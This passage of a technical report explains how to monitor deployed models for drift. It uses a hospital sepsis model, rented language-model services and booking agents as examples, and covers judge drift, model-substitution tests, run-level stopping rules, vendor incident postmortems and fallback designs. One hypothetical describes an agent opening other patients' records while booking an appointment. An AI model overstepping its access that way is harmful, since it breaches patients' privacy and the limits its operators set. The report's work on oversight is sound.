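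Solozobov tries to measure ageing with a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of decisions with known outcomes, the age of the labels, the model's reliability, and how well the old data represent current cases. The label-freshness term falls as e^(−0.02 × days), halving about every 35 days. In a simulation based on card-fraud data, the score after 60 days without labels was 0.418 when nothing else had changed and 0.242 under concept shift. Solozobov chose the weights and decay rate rather than estimating them from failures, so the score can rank situations but is not a probability that the model still works.

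He also tested whether label-free signals could track this decline in 590,540 online transactions. The signals were changes in the scores, in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty. They detected artificial shifts in the inputs in all five monthly windows, whether or not the labels also changed. When he changed only the labels, they detected nothing in any window, as follows from the two-worlds argument. The perfect detection of the other shifts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shift counted as detected if the score fell clearly below its value for the same month without the shift, and a real operator never sees that comparison.

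A simpler way to handle ageing is to assume a maximum speed of change. If the hospital believes the error rate can rise by at most half a percentage point a week, an estimate of 10% from labelled cases rules out a rate above 12% for only four weeks, or less given the uncertainty in the estimate. The hospital would then need a new random sample at least every four weeks. It could do fewer reviews if it assumed a slower rise, but a sudden change, like the one hospitals saw in the first weeks of COVID-19, can make any such assumption false between two samples.

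## Signals for language models and agents

Much of what a language model writes never gets a label, whereas a sepsis prediction eventually does. Suppose the same hospital rents a language model from a supplier to draft discharge letters. Many different letters would be acceptable for one patient, and two doctors may disagree about which are good. The hospital also runs an agent that uses the model to book follow-up appointments. An agent takes a series of actions, such as searching a calendar or sending a message, and receives the result of each before it chooses the next.

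Repeated runs also give different answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one at random according to a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even a temperature of zero leaves some variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the probabilities themselves fluctuate with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling at the same time. One changed answer to a repeated prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, and a monitor has to compare whole distributions of answers.

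The mix of prompts shifts from day to day, and the supplier may change the service without notice while the hospital still sees the same model name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the supplier delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where the supplier removes the model or puts another one behind the name.

### What each signal can test

| Signal | Hypothesis it can test | How it misleads |
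|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts, sent on a schedule | The service answers these prompts as it did before | The prompts may not resemble current use, and small sets are noisy |
| Output features, such as length or refusals | Outputs have the same distribution as the reference outputs | A new mix of prompts changes them too |
| Scores from a judging model | Average quality has not fallen by more than the tolerance | The judge may change, or disagree with people |
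| Tool-call errors | At most a set share of calls fail | The tool may have changed, and an agent that stops using tools makes no errors |
| Task completion | At least a set share of tasks succeed | Tasks may get harder, and a finished task can include an unsafe step |
| User corrections | Users edit or reject no more outputs than before | Users may stop bothering, or all complain after a news story |

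Fixed prompts keep changes in the mix of user requests from affecting the comparison, so a change in the answers must come from the service or the test. These prompts need to be repeated more than people expect. If a model solves 60% of 50 test tasks, its daily score can have a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points from chance alone, which can easily hide a five-point fall.

The computing setup used to run a test also adds error. Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents, and changed only the computing resources that each task could use. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits. The tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. A task that rejects every correct solution can't show a decline in the model, because the model was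 already failing it.

Tool-call errors need a control as well. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed recorded requests to 59 agent tools over eleven weeks and found that the responses of seven changed by more than their usual noise. The hospital can similarly send fixed requests to its calendar without involving the model. If those requests start to fail, the problem is in the calendar.

Task completion shows the hospital only how a run ended. Naveed and colleagues warn that a correct final response can hide loops, needless tool calls and unsafe actions. An agent might book the right appointment after opening three other patients' records, so the log has to cover every step. Naveed and colleagues also found that evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from grey literature and vendors.

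### When the judge changes

Doctors can't check every letter a hospital sends, so many teams use a second language model as a judge that scores each output against written criteria. If the scores fall, either the letters have got worse or the judge, which is usually a rented model too, may have started scoring more strictly.

*Who Drifted*, the comparison in which a rolling z-test raised so many false alarms, proposes a way to tell a decline in the outputs from a change in the judge. Its main monitor is an e-process that tests whether the scores of new outputs have fallen. A second e-process uses 200 old outputs with human scores, called anchors. For every five new outputs, the current judge re-scores one random anchor, and the e-process tests whether the average gap between judge and human scores has moved from its starting value. The anchors and their human scores are fixed, so only a change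 in the judge can move that gap. If both monitors raise an alarm, the method attributes the drop to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of outputs after the main one.

In one test, a newer and more lenient Gemini model replaced the original judge, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Re-scoring the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 new outputs. Using only 50 anchors and re-scoring them a quarter as often revealed it in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

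A stricter scoring prompt was harder to handle because it made the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. But "judge" counted as correct even in the half of these runs where the product had also got worse, so after such a verdict the hospital would have to recalibrate the judge and test the letters again. A lenient judge is more dangerous in one respect, because its higher scores can offset a real decline and keep the main monitor from raising an alarm.

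Frozen anchors also can't show when an unchanged judge no longer suits the work. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge's scores can agree less with people's because new kinds of cases arrive. If the hospital opens a transplant unit, the judge may score transplant letters inaccurately while its scores on the old anchors stay the same.

The remedy is to correct the judge's scores with a fresh human-labelled sample, as in prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge approves 920 of 1,000 letters. A doctor reviews a random 100 of them and approves 88, while the judge approved 93 of the same 100. The judge's approval rate is therefore about five percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 87%. If the judge and doctor disagreed on nine of the 100 letters, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about three points, only slightly smaller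 than that of an estimate from the doctor's reviews alone. The judge adds much precision only if it rarely disagrees with the doctor.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes this kind of check in production. Each week, people labelled about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. The LLM judge stayed within the accepted range throughout a large online trial. That range widens when the human raters disagree more, which is reasonable but makes a real decline harder to detect on difficult cases. The reviewers also repeatedly found failure patterns that didn't show up in the agreement scores, because the scoring criteria had gaps.

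### Whether the supplier still serves the same model

A hospital can also test the service directly. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed this as a two-sample test that compares the service's answers with reference answers to the same prompts. If the model's weights are public, the hospital can run its own copy to produce the reference answers. If the model is proprietary, the hospital has only earlier answers from the same service, so it can detect a change since then but can't tell whether those earlier answers came from the promised model.

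This test compares answers token by token and uses a lot of text. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that an hourly check with 25 prompts would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for their own method. Their method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities that some services return for the most likely tokens. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new mean log-probabilities, and shuffling the old and new samples gives the p-value. On a benchmark of small alterations to five models, the method had an AUROC of 0.92, and the older test had 0.67.

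The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Their rule raised an alarm when a jump was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and exceeded a minimum size, but they did not state its false-alarm rate. No provider they contacted confirmed a specific change. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway returned log-probabilities.

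A later method needs only the tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If g is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature, the first token's share of the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

When two tokens are exactly tied, each has a 50% probability. Suppose a slight change to the model moves g, the difference between their logits, to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises to 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so the other token almost never appears. A low temperature therefore makes a tiny change obvious, but only for tied prompts. The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

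The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually sending each one five tied prompts three times a day. Even when a tie hasn't changed, all three requests return the same token a quarter of the time, so one prompt's results on one day are weak evidence of a change. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. Eight endpoints changed. A public changelog confirmed one case, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

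None of these tests shows whether the service got worse, and a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed. *AgentProv* (2026) examined nine endpoints and found signs in five of them that the provider had added hidden instructions to each prompt. Model Equality Testing rejected equality for all five, but the added instructions could explain this without any model substitution.

A less sensitive test can work better for a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, and the answers stay stable when a provider changes the surrounding instructions. It detected all 155 substitutions tried, with no false rejections in the controls, and found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints were inconsistent with the models they advertised. However, methods calibrated to tell models apart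 typically miss changes in how a provider serves a single model, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

Passing a test is only weak evidence that a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that Model Equality Testing covers only the samples it evaluates and can't certify faithful service. Providers can save money by storing a model's numbers less precisely, and in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of two models. The rank-based test also requires a local copy of the reference model, which rules it out for most proprietary models. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists the test's requirements as 100 queries to the service and 10,000 answers from the local copy.

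### E-valuator: testing one run as it unfolds

Identity tests and judges assess a service over many cases. The hospital would also like to stop a single agent run that is going wrong, preferably before the agent messages a patient. Developers already use verifiers for this, which are models that score a run after each step by its estimated chance of success. Stopping a run whenever its score falls below a threshold means testing it at every step, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm.

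Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, stopping low-scoring runs can stop many that would succeed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, restated here in counts. Suppose that out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 have a score of 0.5% and 1,000 have a score of 50%. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second would succeed. A rule that stops every run scored below 1% therefore stops almost half of the runs that would succeed.

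E-valuator tests the hypothesis that a run will end in a correct result against the alternative that it won't. After step t, with scores S₁ to Sₜ, it calculates

Mₜ = p_fail(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p_success(S₁, …, Sₜ),

which measures how much more typical these scores are of failed runs than of successful ones. Nobody knows the two distributions, so a classifier learns from past runs to predict success from the scores so far. Dividing its odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives Mₜ. If 57% of runs succeed in general and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance, Mₜ is (0.8/0.2) × (0.57/0.43), or about 5.3.

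With the exact ratio, Mₜ would be an e-process and Ville's inequality would supply the threshold. Because the ratio is an estimate, E-valuator instead takes the threshold from a separate set of labelled runs:

1. For each successful run in the set, it records the highest value that Mₜ reached.
2. It sorts these maxima and picks one high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a share α of future successful runs will ever exceed it.
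3. It flags a new run as soon as Mₜ passes that value.

The chance of flagging a successful run is then at most α + δ. The method needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs to set a threshold. With the researchers' split between α and δ, this is 49 runs for a 10% limit and 765 for a 1% limit. With only the minimum number of runs, the threshold is the highest value in the set, and few failing runs will exceed it.

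E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents. The main results used 20% of the runs for calibration. The table gives results for HotpotQA, a question-answering set, with the false alarm rate limited to 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
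| Verifier score with a threshold from labelled runs | 12% | 36% |

The last row shows that combining the scores into a ratio adds a lot of power, and that a careful threshold alone isn't enough. However, a 40% limit is far too loose for most uses. Stopping runs early also loses some correct answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%. The best result in the study was up to 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens.

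The guarantee covers each run separately, so with a 10% limit and 1,000 successful runs a day, the hospital could see 100 false alarms a day on average. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if the supplier changes the agent's model or the verifier, or if the tasks change. E-valuator therefore depends on the other monitors to show when it needs new calibration data.

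### Three faults that evaluations missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report that answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces the reports to three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models.

| Fault | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; first fixes on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
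| A faulty server configuration | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug in the step that selects tokens | Late August to 12 September | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misdirecting 0.8% of requests could lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if all of those requests failed. A daily identity check with 15 requests would have had an 89% chance of missing the faulty servers each day.

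The fault also affected some users much more than others, which the average hid. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. A monitor therefore should not treat messages from one conversation as independent, and the log should record which group of servers answered each message. Comparing error rates between groups could then reveal a fault that barely changes the overall rate.

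User reports led to the investigation, but they were a slow signal. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

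Anthropic said afterwards that it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A fixed limit is probably enough for the character tests.

### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

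The API through which other companies pay to use the models was unaffected. An identity test on the API would have correctly found no change, even as the product built on it got worse.

As in 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If the score fell from 60% to 57%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level would require roughly 3,300 independent tasks before the change and as many after it. Running the same tasks both times would reduce that number.

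Claw Times reports that Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip maker AMD, analysed her team's logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the average number of times the agent read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. This signal is useful because it needs no judge or labels, and it describes how the agent works as well as what it delivers. But the data come from one team's work and can't identify the cause of the drop.

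Her analysis also covered 17,871 blocks of the model's visible reasoning. A member of the Claude Code team replied in the forum thread *Issue* that a February update had hidden the reasoning from the display without reducing it. A monitor that counted visible reasoning would have raised an alarm over a change in the interface. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and to gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

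## Setting thresholds and testing the monitor

Someone must choose a monitor's settings before it starts, and a bad choice can ruin a sound test. Naveed and colleagues found that tools automate most of the work of observing a system and detecting problems, but people still do much of the configuration. The hospital using the sepsis model has to choose a reference period, a tolerance, a false-alarm budget and the smallest harm it wants to detect. It can then check whether it has enough patients to detect that harm in time.

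### The reference period

The reference data should come from a period for which the hospital knows how well the model worked. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, did this for a model that detects nine findings in chest X-rays. They trained it on images from July to September 2019 and used images from October to December, when its accuracy was known, as the reference. Each day, their monitor, MMC+, compares the last 30 days with the reference and combines the differences in image metadata, image appearance and model outputs into one score.

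A three-month reference covers only one season, so a hospital monitor that uses one from the autumn could raise an alarm every January. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends a baseline that covers peak and off-peak periods and seasonal variation. For the hospital, that means at least a year of data, or about 10,400 stays. A hospital with less data can compare new stays with similar earlier ones. Cobb and Van Looveren's *Context-Aware Drift Detection* generalises this approach by testing for differences after accounting for a context that may change harmlessly.

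A longer reference period can also be worse. If the hospital replaced its laboratory analyser in June, a full year of data would mix two kinds of measurement, and a fault that brought back the old readings would partly match the reference. The reference period should therefore start after the last major change and exclude data from known faults.

The hospital also needs to set aside some reference patients for choosing the alarm level. Suppose the monitor scores each patient by the distance to the most similar reference patient. A patient already in the reference set would score zero by matching their own record, so an alarm level based on those scores would be far too low for new patients.

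### Tolerance, budget and smallest harm

The tolerance should depend on how much harm errors cause, and the fallback sets its upper limit. Suppose the clinical rules the hospital used before the model would give a weighted loss of 0.40 per stay, compared with the model's 0.28. Once the model's loss passes 0.40, patients would be better off with the old rules, so the tolerance has to be below 0.12. It should be well below that, because the higher loss continues while the evidence builds up.

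The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much time staff have to investigate them. If each investigation takes an analyst two days and the hospital can spare ten days a year, it can investigate five false alarms a year across all its monitors. It might allow one from the error-rate monitor and four from the others.

The smallest harm worth detecting has to be larger than the tolerance, because no monitor can quickly detect an error rate just above the tolerance. Suppose the hospital tolerates 12% and wants to detect a rise to 16% within six weeks. At 16%, the model makes 12 more wrong decisions a week than it did in validation, so the hospital is accepting about 72 extra wrong decisions before an alarm.

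With one false alarm a year, a monitor that keeps restarting needs roughly 1,330 stays to detect this rise. Collecting them takes nearly seven weeks and the labels take another nine days, so the plan misses its deadline by about two weeks. Allowing a false alarm every month would save less than two weeks. Cutting the tolerance from two percentage points to one would make each error count as stronger evidence, which would save about two and a half weeks and meet the deadline. But the monitor would then also correctly raise alarms for error rates between 11% and 12%, which the hospital had been willing to accept.

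If no setting works, it is better to learn this before deployment than after a year without alarms. The hospital could then pool its cases with other hospitals that use the same model, or accept that it can only detect larger failures in time.

### Many signals at once

Testing 200 features daily at the 1% level gives two false alerts a day on average, or 730 a year. Correlation between the features doesn't change this average, but it makes the alerts arrive in bursts, which staff can easily mistake for a real event.

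Suppose the hospital runs one betting test on each of 200 features and wants at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm on any of them. It can use the Bonferroni correction to divide the 1% equally among the tests. Each test then has at most a 0.01/200 chance of a false alarm and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20,000. The overall 1% limit holds regardless of how the features are related.

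The alternative is to average the wealth of all the gamblers. If Eₖ is the wealth on feature k, the combined evidence is

(E₁ + E₂ + … + E₂₀₀) / 200,

and the alarm goes off at 100. As with the four gamblers who shared one stake, combining unprofitable games gives another unprofitable game, whether or not the features are related.

| | Split budget | Averaged wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rule | Any feature reaches 20,000 | The average reaches 100 |
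| One feature holds all the evidence | Alarm at 20,000 | Alarm at 20,000 |
| 50 features at 400 each, the rest near zero | No alarm | Alarm |
| What the alarm supports | A change in the named feature | A change in at least one feature |

With the same bets, averaging is never slower than splitting, because the total wealth can't be smaller than the wealth of any one feature. Its main disadvantage is that the alarm doesn't identify which feature changed. The hospital can look first at the features with the most wealth, but the 1% limit covers a claim about a single feature only once that feature's wealth reaches 20,000. A single broken feature can also keep the average above 100 for months and hide later changes in the others.

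Averaging also needs a slightly stronger assumption than splitting when the hospital checks continuously. Each gambler's game must stay unprofitable even for someone who knows the history of all 200 features, whereas splitting requires this only for someone who knows that one feature's history. If patients are independent, both conditions can hold even when one patient's heart rate and temperature are closely related.

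Both methods are slow to detect a change in a single feature, because raising the required wealth from 100 to 20,000 slightly more than doubles the delay. Both can also waste weak evidence spread across many features. If all 200 gamblers had doubled their money, their average wealth would be only 2, while the product would be 2²⁰⁰. But multiplying is valid only if the features are independent or each bet accounts for the earlier ones, and vital signs from one patient are clearly related.

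The shares can be unequal. If the hospital gives half of the 1% to the error rate, that monitor needs a wealth of 200 instead of 100, which delays its alarm by only about 15%. The 200 features share the other half and need 40,000 each. This split is sensible because a rise in errors matters more than a change in any one input.

When one model serves several hospitals, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each clinical centre and judges severity by how many of them detect drift. An alarm at one site suggests a local cause, such as a new scanner, while alarms at every site suggest a change to the model itself. However, monitors that share reference data can raise false alarms together, so their agreement is weaker evidence of drift than agreement between independent monitors.

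### Replaying stable periods

The hospital can measure false alarms by running the monitor on stored entries from a period when the model worked well. The replay should use only the data available at each moment, so a sepsis label entered on day nine can't affect the monitor on day three.

A short replay can't confirm a low false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises no alarm in one year of data, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year. Confirming a rate of one a year or less takes about three years of data without an alarm. The hospital can build hundreds of artificial years by drawing whole weeks at random from its stable period. This keeps daily patterns but loses seasonal ones, and the artificial years can include only the kinds of weeks already in the log.

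Merkow and colleagues replayed X-rays from July 2019 to June 2021 with a preset alarm level of 10. The monitor raised no alarms in the 234 daily windows before Massachusetts declared a COVID-19 emergency on 10 March 2020. This is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems, because each window covers 30 days and shares 29 of them with the next. The 234 windows amount to about eight separate months, some of which supplied the training and reference data. Even eight fully independent months without an alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 31% a month.

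In the replay, judging by the counts of missed windows, the score crossed 10 about 27 days after the declaration. The monitor therefore took nearly the full length of its 30-day window to detect one of the largest shifts a hospital is likely to see. An alarm level chosen in hindsight to best separate the windows before and after the declaration would not have triggered an alarm any sooner.

A replay must also use the same sample sizes as the live comparison. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that compares the average embedding of an agent's 100 most recent pieces of reasoning with the average of 500 reference pieces. When the nominal 5% threshold was set by comparing one half of the reference set with the other, an unchanged agent exceeded it about 90% of the time.

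As with the population stability index, the noise in this comparison grows with 1/n + 1/m. Two halves of 250 give 0.008, while 500 against 100 gives 0.012, so the live distances are typically about 50% larger even when nothing has changed. Distances between averages of long embeddings can vary so little that this increase puts most of them above the threshold. Resampling with 500 and 100 cases fixes this.

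### Injecting known shifts

The hospital also has to simulate failures, because a stable period can't show whether the monitor detects them. To simulate a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16%, it can take 10,000 stored stays and, from stay 5,001 on, turn each correct prediction into an error with probability 6.7%. It repeats this a few hundred times and records how many stays pass between the change and the alarm. It needs the spread of these delays as well as the average, because a monitor that takes five weeks on average may still take ten in one run out of ten.

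The hospital should vary the size, speed and starting point of the shift. Starting the shift late shows whether a long good record delays detection, and a rise to 11.5% should cause hardly any alarms because it is within the tolerance. The hospital should also inject realistic faults, such as missing lactate results or temperatures in the wrong unit, preferably copied from past incidents. The documentation of SafeML, a software package that compares a classifier's inputs with reference data, recommends trying window sizes and thresholds on both normal and shifted data. It also recommends defining what the surrounding system should do when a result is uncertain or exceeds the threshold.

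Random errors are an easier test than real failures, which tend to affect particular patients. A monitor tuned to the injected shifts may also do worse on types that were not injected. The hospital can partly check for this by reserving a few types of shift for the final test.

### Augur: planning for drift before deployment

*Augur* (2022) makes shift injection a step in model development. Lewis and colleagues designed this framework for organisations that lack the data or resources to retrain their models regularly. Developers first study how a model reacts to drift and use the results to decide which metrics to monitor in operation and what thresholds to set.

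*Research Review 2021* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes the test harness built by Lewis's project, and *Code for Augur LENS* shows how its parts fit together:

1. A tool called Trainer fits an image model. The project chose models that detect objects in satellite images.
2. Drifter builds a shifted dataset from the original one. It takes samples from a series of bins, and a drift module decides which bin supplies the next sample. Switching bins suddenly, gradually or repeatedly produces different kinds of drift.
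3. Predictor runs the model on the shifted data and calculates metrics. Some measure the distance between two distributions, and others measure how far the results in a time interval depart from a time-series prediction.
4. Developers compare the metrics with the model's performance, choose thresholds, and build the same detection libraries into the production system.

For the sepsis model, the bins could be age groups. Developers could gradually raise the share of patients over 80 until the error rate passes 12%, then set an input monitor's alarm just below that share. The threshold would then be based on this model's error rate, unlike the customary thresholds for the population stability index.

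Lewis and colleagues present their experiments as an initial demonstration of the process, the metrics and the libraries. The experiments support doing this work before deployment, but they don't establish that the chosen thresholds will keep working over years of live use. The harness draws existing samples from bins, and each sample keeps its original label, so Drifter can change the mix of patients but can't simulate a new virus that changes what the same symptoms mean.

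Much of the same team later built Portend. In *Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation*, Hansen, Echeverria and colleagues (2025) tested it on a drone that works out its position from images. They induced drift in test data, measured how the model responded, and set an alert for when confidence in the model's output fell below what the drone needed. They report that Portend detected the drift effectively. Its metric is based on the confidence cut-off method, which did badly on rotated digits, so a good result on one system may not carry over to another.

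### Running the monitor silently

After replay and injection, the hospital can connect the monitor to live data but send its alarms only to a small evaluation team. This stage reveals faults that do not appear in stored logs, such as data arriving out of order, labels arriving later than planned, or duplicate entries for patients who change wards.

A silent month is a poor test of the false-alarm rate. A monitor that averages six false alarms a year, six times the hospital's target, would still raise none in a given month about 61% of the time. The team should therefore judge this stage mainly by whether the monitor's inputs and calculations match the log.

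The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent monitor finds a serious failure. Ignoring the failure to protect the trial would put patients at risk, so someone on the team needs the authority to act. Before the monitor goes live, the team can send an alarm marked as a test through the whole chain to check that it reaches the right person at night and at weekends.

### Who reads the alerts

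How much attention an alert deserves depends on how often the model fails. If it fails once every two years and the monitors raise five false alerts a year, about one alert in 11 is real. With 730 false alerts a year, only about one in 1,460 is real, so ignoring an alert would nearly always be the right decision.

Practitioners call this problem alert fatigue. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews and case studies in which poorly calibrated thresholds and two-sample tests produced too many alerts. This evidence shows that the problem exists, but it doesn't measure how many real failures people miss because of it.

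A correct alert can still be hard to interpret, so reducing the number of alerts solves only part of the problem. In an example from the same survey, a model predicts which customers will leave, and its data show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless; a competitor's sale, which could mean that the model needs retraining; or a change in the data format, which needs a repair. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check campaign dates, data-pipeline errors and market news.

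Many teams don't record this kind of context. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations. Six of the groups recorded summary measures of the model's predictions, but only one recorded the version of the rule that turns predictions into actions. If someone at the hospital lowered the sepsis alert cut-off, a team without that record could spend days looking for a change in the patients. Four groups were at an early stage, which the study defines as mostly manual work with basic tracking that teams rarely act on.

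An analyst who can rule out data faults should read the sepsis model's alerts first, and a named doctor should judge whether patients are at risk. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that existing mechanisms rarely connect signals from a running system to human accountability. Each alert should include the hypothesis that failed, the estimated size of the change, when it probably began, which patients it affects, and any recent changes to software or procedures.

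Experts can write down some of the context in advance. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose collecting experts' knowledge of events that cause concept drift and making it available to the staff on call. At the hospital, a list of these events could include the flu season, new antibiotic guidelines and the opening of a transplant unit.

Context also makes it easier to explain away a real failure. For example, staff can plausibly attribute almost any winter alarm to flu season. Those who do should also write down what they expect to see if they are right, such as a return to normal by April, and reopen the case if that doesn't happen.

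Even when an input alarm is correct, staff need labelled cases to judge the harm. In Merkow and colleagues' data, the model got worse at detecting enlarged hearts after the score passed 10, but better at detecting lung opacity.

### When to replace the reference data

The X-ray data never returned to their pre-pandemic state, and the MMC+ score stayed high until the study ended in mid-2021. An alarm that stays on for over a year can't signal a second problem, so at some point the hospital needs a new reference.

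The hospital should replace the reference only after a change that it has identified and approved, such as new record software or a new version of the model. It then collects labelled cases from after the change and checks the model's error rate against the original limit of 12%. If the model passes, those cases become the new reference, and the hospital also keeps the old one. If the model fails, the hospital should not use those cases as a reference, because the monitor would then treat the higher error rate as normal. The total false-alarm budget has to cover every restart of the monitor, as it does with vendor updates.

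Replacing the reference on a fixed schedule is more dangerous. Suppose the sepsis model's error rate starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point a month, and the hospital replaces its baseline with the latest results every quarter. Each quarter is 1.5 points worse than the last, within the two-point tolerance, so even a perfect monitor would never raise an alarm. The error rate would be 16% after a year and 22% after two. If the hospital had kept the original baseline, the error rate would have passed the limit after four months.

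Approved changes can hide a decline in the same way. If the hospital accepts three updates that each add two points, and measures the tolerance from the new level each time, it also ends up at 16%. The reference for patients' measurements can move with each approved change, but the limit on risk should stay fixed unless someone with authority over patient safety raises it. The hospital can then run two comparisons, one with recent data to detect sudden changes and one with the original limit to detect slow decline.

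Regular retraining doesn't remove the need for that fixed limit. In *Matchmaker*, Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues found accuracy drops of up to 40% in two models in use at a leading cloud provider, despite frequent retraining. *Research Review 2021* warns that without an analytic basis for the retraining interval, organisations may correct a decline too slowly or redeploy models too often. If the hospital took a new baseline at every retraining, it would compare each model only with its predecessor and could miss a decline that built up over successive models.

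## Moving from an alarm to a conservative fallback

A fixed limit on risk protects patients only if the hospital acts when the model exceeds it. Engineers of aircraft and factories faced a similar problem decades ago, when they wanted to use software too complicated to check fully. They developed the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a capable but unverified component that is normally in control, a simpler component that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control from the first to the second.

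### How Simplex works

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a faster one. They can still use the fast program safely:

1. The fast program sorts the list through an interface that lets it reorder items but not add, change or delete them.
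2. A short check goes through the result once and confirms that it is in order.
3. If the result fails the check, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The output is always correct, whatever bugs the fast program contains, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

A steering command is harder to check because nobody can tell in the moment whether it is the right one. The monitor instead checks whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the trusted controller could recover, and allows it if so. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and was written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

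Neither check is possible for a sepsis prediction. When the model returns a probability of 23%, no quick test can confirm it, and the hospital can only judge the model from many outcomes. A hospital that copies the Simplex arrangement doesn't get the same protection, because some patients have already received wrong predictions by the time a statistical alarm goes off.

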